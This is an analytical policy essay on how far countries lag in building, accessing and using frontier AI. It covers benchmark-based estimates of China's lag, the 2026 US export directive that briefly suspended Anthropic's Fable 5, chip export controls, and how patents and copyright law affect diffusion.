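Developers can see public benchmarks and train for them. They may train a model on similar problems until its score rises, or fail to remove the test questions from its training data. Either way, the model's score improves more than its ability to do unfamiliar work. All developers have a reason to raise their public scores, but Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch suspects that makers of open-weight models train harder for the public tests. If so, an index built largely on public scores makes the lag look shorter than it is.

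Kimi K3's results show how much the choice of tests matters. At launch, Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and its model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or the ability to act as an agent, and none covered cyber skills or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

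Estimates of Kimi K3's lag also differ between two independent indexes. scaling01 calculated a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On the ECI, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. The shorter lag may be accurate for everyday office and coding work, so both figures could be useful. The ECI figure is the better guide to general capability, because the ECI's broader set of tests makes it harder for a model to score well through a few strengths.

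Private tests can also err in the other direction, making the lag look longer than it is. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

Government testers have looked more closely at Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In another test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models became able to run arbitrary code in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

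The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models, so a model that is far behind on average can still sometimes succeed at a dangerous task. The joint test doesn't estimate the lag in months. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

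### Models that outsiders cannot test

We can measure how far behind a country is in two ways, and the choice affects how much unreleased models distort the published lag. The *backward-looking* lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The *forward-looking* lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level.

All the lags in the table are backward-looking, meaning they depend only on when American developers passed the current Chinese level. They do not change if an American company builds a far better model and withholds it. For example, scaling01 puts the restricted Claude Mythos Preview at 161, well above Kimi K3, but Kimi K3's lag would be the same if Mythos Preview did not exist.

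Holding models back can distort the published lag by hiding when American developers reached a given level. If the American models closest to Kimi K3 were used internally for six weeks before release, as Mythos Preview was before its announcement, and Chinese companies released theirs immediately, the true lag would be six weeks longer than the published one.

Hidden models can make a much bigger difference to the forward-looking measure. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese scores and projected that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview launched (plausible range about 9 to 14 months). That is roughly twice the backward-looking lag for Kimi K3. This is one analyst's projection, and it relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview and on the Chinese trend continuing.

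That trend may already be slowing. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reported in November that Z.ai had missed the planned release date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. New American limits on using advanced chips in overseas data centres could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the gap between its major models to grow from six months to at least twelve if it lost all its overseas computing power.

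Slower releases lengthen the lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as earlier ones were. On Epoch's measure, a country's lag grows by a day every day until its developers release a better model. If China had only one leading company, and it released a new model every twelve months instead of every six, the average lag would rise by three months. China has several leading companies, so the effect would be smaller unless they all slowed down together. Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week, and says a new design lets it match models three to four times its size.

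### Cheaper training helps followers and leaders

Each year, developers need less money to train a model of a given ability, because chips improve and researchers find more efficient methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why leading developers can still stay ahead. Through an *access effect*, more developers can afford to reach a given level of ability. Through a *performance effect*, every developer gets more from the same budget. The companies with the largest budgets benefit from the performance effect too, and can use it to reach new capabilities first.

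A simple case shows how the two effects can produce a steady lag. Suppose that everyone learns of better methods at the same time, that budgets stay constant, and that a leader spends R times as much on training as a follower. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, the follower reaches the leader's level after

ln(R) / ln(g) years.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that g is about six. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would then be about 15 months behind, and would reach each capability level that much later than the leader. The lag would shrink only if the follower's budget grew faster than the leader's, or if the follower used its budget better or copied some of the leader's work.

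Real followers seem to do better than this. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about a ninth to a twelfth of the computing power behind GPT-5. The two models are less than 2 points apart on the index, and GPT-5 was less than six months old. At a sixfold yearly improvement, the computing power needed to match GPT-5 should have fallen only to about two-fifths of the original amount in that time. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large enough to suggest that something else helped Moonshot. It may have used its computing power better, or learned from American models through distillation. By then, the best American model was about 6 points ahead of Kimi K2.5.

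The access effect means that a dangerous capability will soon spread beyond its first developer unless somebody stops it. The performance effect means that the developers with the most computing power will usually encounter new dangers first. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore want those developers to test their models for emerging risks and share what they learn, and they want governments to prepare for when many others have the same capability.

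### Who uses AI

Microsoft publishes the broadest regular comparison of AI use. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who use generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. It starts from anonymised records of activity on devices that run its software, then adjusts for how many people have a computer or use a phone instead. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra et al., 2025) describes the method.

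Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts AI adoption in the second half of 2025 at 64% in the United Arab Emirates, 61% in Singapore and 28% in the United States. Small, rich countries with good internet connections and governments that promote AI can evidently reach higher adoption than the country that builds the best models.

The report also compares the Global North, roughly the world's rich countries, with the Global South. In late 2025 the shares were 24.7% in the North and 14.1% in the South, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap grew to 12.1 points in the first quarter of 2026 and 12.6 in the second, so by this measure the South is falling further behind. But the ratio between the two shares stayed between 1.75 and 1.79, which means that in relative terms use grew about as fast in the South as in the North.

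The 12.6-point gap and the ratio between the two rates imply that about 29% of working-age people in the North used AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 16% to 17% in the South. The North was already at about 23% in the first half of 2025, so the South is more than a year behind. At its recent pace, the South would need another two to three years to reach the North's late-2025 level. It would probably take less time if adoption sped up, as it usually does at this stage of an S-curve.

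If both groups were following the same curve a fixed time apart, like the two countries in the hospital example, the ratio should already have fallen from 1.75 to about 1.71. It didn't, which weakly suggests that the South's lag in time is also growing, but errors in the estimates could easily explain so small a difference.

### How much they use it

Usage volume is a better measure of intensity of use than the number of users, but each developer has data only on its own customers.

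Anthropic's usage index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In the company's September 2025 report, Israel led with 7, followed by Singapore with 4.6 and Australia with 4.1. The United States scored 3.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The range is much wider than in Microsoft's data, partly because Claude is especially popular with programmers, whose numbers vary greatly between countries.

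Countries with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% more Claude use per person. At that rate, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per person. This correlation need not mean that income itself drives use. Richer countries also have more software companies, faster connections and more people who can easily pay for a subscription in dollars. Anthropic's January 2026 report found no clear sign that countries with low use were catching up, even though differences between American states were shrinking.

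OpenAI's data also suggest that income is not the whole explanation. The threefold difference between countries that Osborne reports is in use per person of the models' reasoning abilities, which suit harder problems. Some poorer countries make heavy use of advanced features, while some richer ones use ChatGPT mostly for simple requests. OpenAI uses the term *capability overhang* for the gap between what AI systems can already do and what people, businesses and countries get out of them. The company sells these advanced features and wants governments to promote them, so it has an interest in presenting low use as a problem to solve. This doesn't cast doubt on the usage counts, but it is a reason to be careful with the term, which assumes that more use would bring more benefit.

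China is the largest gap in these data. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models there, so their data leave out the country with the second-strongest developers and a very large number of users. Someone in Shanghai who reaches Claude through a server in Singapore may count as a user in Singapore. Microsoft estimates Chinese use, but many people there use AI through local phone apps that Microsoft cannot observe directly.

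Open-weight models create a similar problem everywhere. A company in Kenya or Brazil that runs a Chinese model on its own machines sends no requests to the developer, so the developer can't count its use. If poorer countries rely more on such models because they are cheap, the American companies' figures will overstate the difference in AI use between rich and poor countries.

### Is this the old pattern again?

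AI has clearly arrived sooner than earlier technologies did, even the internet, and the building lag is short as well, at least for China.

Intensity is harder to compare, because the available figures treat income differently. Comin and Mestieri adjusted for income and found that non-Western countries used earlier technologies at 47% of the level one would expect from Western use. Microsoft's figures, which are not adjusted for income, put the share of people who use AI in the Global South at about 56% of the share in the North. That makes the North's share about 1.8 times the South's, and the gap in incomes is far larger.

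Anthropic's figures can be compared with the historical ones by measuring use relative to income. If a country with a tenth of the income uses a fifth as much Claude per person, it uses twice as much relative to its income. By this measure, poor countries are using AI more intensively than rich ones, the opposite of what happened with telephones and cars. This is a reason to doubt that AI will repeat the old divergence, but not yet a strong one. Claude's users in poor countries may be a small group of programmers with incomes far above the national average, and their use is weak evidence of how much the hospitals and tax offices around them use AI.

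## Who decides which countries get a new system first?

In May 2023, Google opened its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries and territories, many of them poor. Bard did not reach the European Union, one of the world's richest markets, until July. Income partly explains how much a country uses AI, but access lag usually comes from a decision. The government of a producing country may forbid a sale, a company may postpone a launch, or the government of a receiving country may withhold approval.

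A system becomes lawfully available only when the last of the required approvals is given. Suppose an export ban lasts three months and the receiving country's privacy review runs during two of them. The country waits three months rather than five, and a faster privacy review would not shorten the wait.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, its version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the company received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

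The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

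The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the government had learned of it. Anthropic considered the weakness minor and argued that if regulators recalled models over findings like this one, no developer could release anything new. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

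Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and trained a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations, which included more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

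The Commerce Department attached conditions to lifting the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

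Although the order singled out foreigners, it created no lag between countries for Fable 5. Users in the United States and France lost the model on the same evening and got it back on the same day. But there was a lag for Mythos 5, which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could access only in September, as reported in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). An EU spokesman confirmed the access on 10 September, three months after the model's release and almost eleven weeks after the first American organisations had regained it.

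It isn't clear who was responsible for ENISA's wait. The EU had been negotiating with Anthropic, and Anthropic said at the end of June that it was still coordinating with the US government on access for international partners. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, so it had advanced AI to work with while it waited.

The episode also shows that access lag does not measure whether a country's access will last. Britain had no access lag for Fable 5, but according to the British member of parliament Al Carns, hospitals, companies and researchers there suddenly lost the model three days after the launch.

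### A request to OpenAI

On the day some American organisations got Mythos 5 back, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. At the US government's request, it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners, and it told the government who they were. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says OpenAI planned a general release within weeks and did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, defenders against cyberattacks and partners abroad.

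OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order telling federal agencies to set up a framework that would let developers give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful new models (Fortune, 2026). The agencies had not yet defined how the reviews would work when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026).

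A month of government testing before any release delays Americans and foreigners equally, so it lengthens adoption lags everywhere without adding to anyone's access lag. A limited preview does add to other countries' access lag if most of the chosen partners are American, because those countries get access weeks after the United States. The choice of partners therefore matters to other countries at least as much as the length of the review.

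### What allies made of it

European politicians had long worried that Washington might switch off services their countries depended on, and many saw the June order as proof. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and pointed out that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects similar statements from Britain, Finland and Germany. The European Commission was more restrained. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier agreed that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (quoted in Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

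A week after the controls ended, NATO leaders met in Ankara. Access to frontier AI hardly featured on the official agenda, but Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, describes allies who wanted the most cyber-capable models for their own defence and resented Washington's swings between restricting and widening access. At first, only a few countries, including Britain, had been able to evaluate Mythos.

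An analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disputed the talk in Europe of a "kill switch" and argued that the episode was probably a security problem in need of better governance. The events of June fit that reading fairly well, since the order also cut off American customers and ended once the government was satisfied with the fix. But a European hospital would still have no control over a future order.

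### Chips and the building lag

Long before the June directive cut off finished models, the United States had begun restricting the chips needed to train and run them. Since 2022 it has required licences to sell certain advanced chips to China. These controls mainly affect the building lag, because they make it harder for Chinese developers to build the next model but don't stop anyone in China from using an existing one.

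The formula in the previous section gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a control that halves a follower's computing power adds

ln(2) / ln(6) ≈ 0.39 years,

or between four and five months, to its lag. The real effect may be smaller, because developers can partly make up for a shortage of computing power, as Moonshot seems to have done. Controls also take time to work, because chips that a company already owns keep running.

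In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend the controls to most of the world. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies such as Japan and South Korea could buy chips almost freely. Most countries, including Poland and India, faced limits on how many they could buy. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could get almost none. The rule also controlled the parameters of the most powerful closed models.

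In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and negotiate with individual countries instead, as Digital Watch's *US scraps Biden AI chip export rule* describes. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the department had stopped enforcing the rule but had not withdrawn it. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters that the rule was still legally in effect and that they should weigh the risk of ignoring it. The department formally removed most of the rule, including the control on model parameters, in November 2026.

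Meanwhile, the United States loosened its policy on chip exports to China. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Under a rule issued the following January, officials review licence applications for chips of this class case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them (Federal Register, 2026). Exporters must show that sales to China won't delay American orders, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of those to US customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

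Officials approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send to China, according to congressional records described in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Nobody has publicly established how many chips arrived, so the approvals are a poor measure of what Chinese developers gained.

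Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries, because controls on physical exports did not cover remote use. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million points on the government's scale of processing performance, or roughly 760 H200 chips at about 15,800 points each. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

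The November rule also affects countries that are not its main target. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips because American officials see a high risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. The rule exempts qualifying American companies, so a Brazilian university that wants to train its own model may wait longer for chips than an American cloud company building in Brazil, even though nobody accuses the university of wrongdoing. A control meant to lengthen China's building lag can also lengthen Brazil's and push Brazilian users towards American suppliers.

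Congress may add more chip restrictions. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The bills were not yet law in early December.

It is hard to tell whether the controls have worked. China came much closer to the American frontier between 2023 and late 2025, while the controls were in force, but it might have come closer still without them. Reports that Z.ai delayed its flagship model and that Moonshot expects longer gaps between models suggest that chips now constrain Chinese developers, but these reports rely on unnamed sources.

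Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that restricting chip sales to China could help Huawei build a protected market for its own chips, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes selling China any powerful chips or chipmaking equipment (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with companies that would use them. The disagreement is largely about how fast Huawei would improve if Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's products. Sales could prolong China's dependence on American suppliers if they slowed Huawei down, but otherwise they would bring the United States little beyond revenue.

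### Companies that launch late or stay away

Companies often delay launches without any order from their own government. Several examples involve the EU, where the usual reason is regulation.

Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023 and in the EU on 13 July, an access lag of just under four months. It had planned to launch in the EU in June, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Google's main privacy regulator in the EU, said the company had not yet supplied the necessary information, including an assessment of the risks to people's data. Google answered the regulator's questions, added privacy controls and launched a few weeks later.

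Meta's assistant took longer. In June 2024 the company paused its European launch after the Irish regulator asked it to delay training its models on public posts by Facebook and Instagram users. Meta argued that without local data the product would be second-rate. A limited version arrived in March 2025 and could only chat in text, so European users still had fewer features than Americans. (Meta has also used the licences of some open-weight models to exclude people in the EU.)

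Apple's case shows more clearly that the law made a difference. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, which requires certain large companies to let competitors' products work with their own. Apple said complying could put users' privacy and security at risk. The features launched on American iPhones in October 2024 and on European ones at the end of March 2025. The Act's obligations covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, and Mac users in the EU could use the features from October if they set their computer to American English.

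The comparison rules out poor infrastructure or lack of demand as the main cause of the five-month delay. It does not show whether the law made an earlier launch impractical or Apple used the delay to pressure regulators. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took Apple's announcement as an admission that the features would hold back competition. Outsiders cannot easily test either explanation, because only Apple knows how much work compliance would have taken.

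Delays like these are not inevitable. European customers had Fable 5 from its launch until the American order ended their access. The three older cases also involved companies whose products handled the personal data of hundreds of millions of Europeans or were subject to special competition rules. A start-up that sells model access to businesses has fewer such obligations.

Exclusions tend to last much longer than delays. OpenAI began blocking access from China to its developer services in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies majority-owned by firms from China or other countries where it does not sell. It cited the risk that such companies might have to share data with their government or help its military. The rule applies even to a company based in Singapore if Chinese firms own most of it.

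### Governments that block or license

Receiving governments can also delay access. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the model and no check on users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users, gave people more information and a way to object to the use of their data, and restored the service on 28 April. In January 2025 the same authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot after the Chinese company gave answers that the regulator considered wholly insufficient. The order could stop the company from processing Italians' data through its app, but it could do little about copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

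Under rules in force since 15 August 2023, China requires providers of public AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers test their models on two sets of questions. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought not to answer and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Many questions in the first set concern politically forbidden subjects, so the assessment is a form of censorship as well as a safety check.

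Chinese companies have to wait too. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, in the first group of approved services. By the end of 2024 the authorities had registered 302 services, which suggests that registration had become routine for domestic companies. The rules don't apply to systems that a company or research institute uses internally and does not offer to the public. A Chinese factory could therefore use a model months before Chinese consumers could.

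American companies refuse to sell their services in China, and Chinese authorities block foreign services or decline to register them. American policy is therefore only part of the reason China lacks access. If OpenAI changed its policy, its access lag in China would probably continue.

### Is staged access worth the cost?

Releasing a model to a few users first makes most sense when the developer keeps it on its own servers. If testers find a weakness, the company can fix it before millions of people have the model, or withdraw access from the few who have it. If the developer releases the model's weights, it can't fix or withdraw the copies people have downloaded. The Trump administration also feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse the most advanced models, and even a short delay might be of some use against that threat.

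The events of June are weak evidence for this argument. The suspension gave Anthropic time to improve its filter. But when the company tested other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, those models found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. If those results are right, attackers could already do what the order was meant to prevent. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and outsiders can't compare the two accounts without the government's evidence.

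Staging by nationality is also a crude way to keep a tool from attackers, because it lets in American criminals and shuts out the people who protect a hospital in Lyon. Staging by role, with vetted defenders in any friendly country going first, fits the security argument better. This is roughly what Anthropic intended with Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations early access for cyber defence. However, vetting people in thirty countries takes time, and each additional partner increases the risk that someone will steal or misuse access.

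Any form of staged access gains time only until another developer offers a similar model without the restrictions. A two-week hold can end before then, but Chinese open-weight models are only months behind American ones, so a year-long hold would mainly keep American models from foreign customers while Chinese companies supplied the capability instead.

The main argument against staged access is that the damage to trust outlasts the protection. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control may increase American influence in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. *Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, draws a similar conclusion and calls for Europe to build its own capacity for frontier research. It warns that putting American companies' data centres in France would not help, since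 Washington could still order those companies to cut off the service.

So far there is more evidence of alarmed statements than of a real shift. The European Commission published its plan for technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the directive, so the directive can't have caused it. The plan aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade but has no confirmed financing, and it would apply a strong European standard to only about 10% of cloud contracts. Europe gets more than 80% of its technology from outside the EU. Even governments that want to switch will need years, and The Decoder reports that European experts disagree about what to do in the meantime.

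Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford, also interviewed by Nolan, questions whether Europe should try to match American systems if the difference is only a few percentage points. She prefers smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries. That seems right for much everyday work. A hospital that lost Fable 5 could switch to Anthropic's previous model the same evening. The argument is weaker for cyber defence, where a few months' difference in capability can decide whether a defender or an attacker finds a flaw first.

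For that reason, ENISA's three-month wait is harder to justify than the nineteen days without Fable 5. The agency helps defend European networks, and it was asking for a tool that Anthropic had reserved for defenders. If there were security reasons for the delay, neither Anthropic nor the US government has made them public.

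## How do intellectual property rules speed or slow the spread of AI?

A patent can bring a new product to a country sooner, because a company protected from copying has more reason to sell there. It can also keep the product out if the owner doesn't sell there, because nobody else may supply it. With new medicines, the best-studied case, the first effect was stronger. AI developers rely much less on patents than drug companies do. Copyright, secrecy and licence terms matter more to them, and these affect different lags.

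### How patents affected the launch of new drugs

Lovastatin, a cholesterol drug whose American sales peaked at more than $1 billion a year, went on sale in Egypt in 1999, twelve years after the United States approved it. *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs* (Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, 2016) found that such delays were common. The study tracked when 642 drugs, all first sold between 1983 and 2002, went on sale in up to 76 countries. Half of the drugs reached 18 countries or fewer in that period.

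The study counts a launch as the first sale of a drug's active ingredient in a country, whether by the inventor or by a firm that copied it. It therefore measures the net effect of patents, because a country that got drugs quickly by letting local firms copy them would have a short lag.

In countries without drug patents, it took eight years for a quarter of the drugs to arrive. In countries with long patents it took 2.6 years. Strong price controls went with a wait of five years instead of three. But rich countries also tend to have longer patents, so these raw comparisons could mislead. Cockburn and his co-authors therefore estimated the chance that a drug would launch at a given moment if it had not launched already:

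h(t) = α · t^(α−1) · e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …).

Here t is the time since the drug's first launch anywhere. The x's describe the country and the drug, including patents, price controls, income and population, and each β measures how much one of them affects the chance of a launch. The estimate for α is about 0.61, which is below 1, so the chance of a launch falls over time and a drug that isn't launched in a country early may never be launched there.

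In this model, a policy with coefficient β multiplies the expected lag by e^(−β/α). Long patents on the drug itself (β = 0.335) shorten the lag by 42%. (The published figure of 55% is a difference in logarithms.) Strong price controls (β = −0.153) lengthen it by 28%. With the fullest set of control variables, long patents shorten the lag by about 31%.

To launch a drug, a company has to get it approved, find distributors, inform doctors and persuade insurers to pay, and it has to repeat most of this in every country. Suppose this costs $10 million in one country, and the drug then earns $2 million a year there until copies appear. The company will launch if it has eight years of protection left, because it can expect to earn $16 million, but not if it has three years left and can expect only $6 million. Without a patent, the drug may not arrive at all, because a copier would face much of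 the same cost and the next copier could undercut it.

Two further results support this explanation. Patents of twelve years or less on the drug itself had no clear effect on the chance of launch, as one would expect if approval usually comes about ten years after the patent application. Long patents had about 40% less effect in countries with strong price controls, where protection is worth less.

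Firms that copied drugs also helped them arrive sooner, though. Some countries, including India from 1971 to 2005, allowed patents only on the method of making a drug, so local firms could sell the same drug if they found another way to make it. In Cockburn and colleagues' simulations, a short patent of this kind cut the lag by about a quarter compared with no patents, although few countries had such a system. Countries with more expertise in chemical engineering also got drugs somewhat sooner.

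The main doubt about the study is that governments choose their patent laws, and one that wants foreign medicine may strengthen patents and speed up approvals in the same year. To address this, the study used political features, such as whether the governing party was left or right of centre, to predict patent policy. By this method, long patents cut the launch lag by 69% and price controls more than doubled it. The method works only if those political features affect launches through patents and price controls alone, which is debatable, since a pro-business government might also cut red tape. When the study instead compared each country with itself over time, long drug patents still brought faster launches, but long patents on manufacturing methods seemed to slow them. The direction of the main result looks solid, including in poorer countries, but its size is uncertain.

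Earlier arrival can also come with higher prices. Research cited by Cockburn and his co-authors found that patents raised prices in India by 3–6%. Another study, of 59 countries, found that patented drugs had modestly higher prices but also higher sales, perhaps because a protected seller has more reason to promote its product.

### Patent reform and technology transfer

Stronger patents may also affect where companies take their know-how. *Do Stronger Intellectual Property Rights Increase International Technology Transfer?* (Branstetter, Fisman and Foley, 2006) studied American multinationals in 16 countries that reformed their intellectual property laws between 1982 and 1999. After a reform, the companies' local branches paid their parent companies more to use their technology and spent more on research. The technology payments rose by more than 30% for branches of companies that had relied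 heavily on American patents.

Higher payments alone could mean the branches paid more for the same technology. This would fit the objection, described in NBER's *Intellectual Property Rights and International Technology Transfer*, that stronger rights mostly move money from developing countries to foreign patent holders. The rise in local research spending makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. But the data cover transfers inside American companies, so they don't measure how much local firms lost when they could no longer copy.

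Google patented the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, after its researchers described it in a public paper in 2017. Developers in the United States, China and France have built on that design ever since, and Google has not publicly tried to stop them. Patents therefore have not determined how far some countries lag behind others in building AI.

### Where may a developer train a model?

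Copyright law differs widely on whether a developer needs permission to copy works for training.

| Place | May a company copy works to train a commercial model? | Can owners refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes, since 2019, if the aim is not to enjoy the work itself | No, but the copying must not unreasonably harm them |
| Singapore | Yes, since 2021, for computer analysis of works it can lawfully access | No, and a contract cannot remove the right |
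| European Union | Yes, under a 2019 directive, for works it can lawfully access | Yes, by reserving their rights, for online works in machine-readable form |
| Britain | Not without permission, because the exception covers only non-commercial research | Yes |
| United States | It depends on fair use, which courts decide case by case | Only if a court finds that the copying is not fair |

The EU's highest court is now considering its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the use of its news articles by the Gemini chatbot. In an opinion published on 3 November 2026, the court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, said the text-and-data-mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

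An important limit, according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), is that developers may not collect material from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule and may never reach the question. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) considers the questions about training hypothetical, partly because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He also warns that some of his views on such hypothetical questions are provisional.

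His advice about chatbot answers could affect access more directly. He suggests that the legality of fetching a news article and retelling it should depend on whether the chatbot got past a paywall or similar barrier, and on whether the answer reuses so much of the article's wording that the reader no longer needs the original. A company couldn't avoid these tests by moving training to another continent, because they would apply to the answers it gives users in Europe. If the judges follow this advice, some companies may delay or weaken their news features there.

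US law on training AI with copyrighted work remains unsettled, although developers have won some cases. Judges decide whether copying is fair use by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta in cases about books, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) reports that both decisions depended on the facts of each case. Anthropic also paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies, according to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

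The first appeals court to rule on AI training, however, decided against the developer. ROSS Intelligence had built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos and based many of the questions in them on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. On 29 September 2026, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held for the Third Circuit court of appeals that copyright protected the headnotes and that ROSS had not made fair use of them.

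ROSS had argued that its customers never saw the headnotes. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the court looked at the purpose of the finished product, which was the same as Westlaw's, and gave little weight to the training step. ROSS could also have written its questions from some ten million free court opinions, but it used the headnotes because that was easier.

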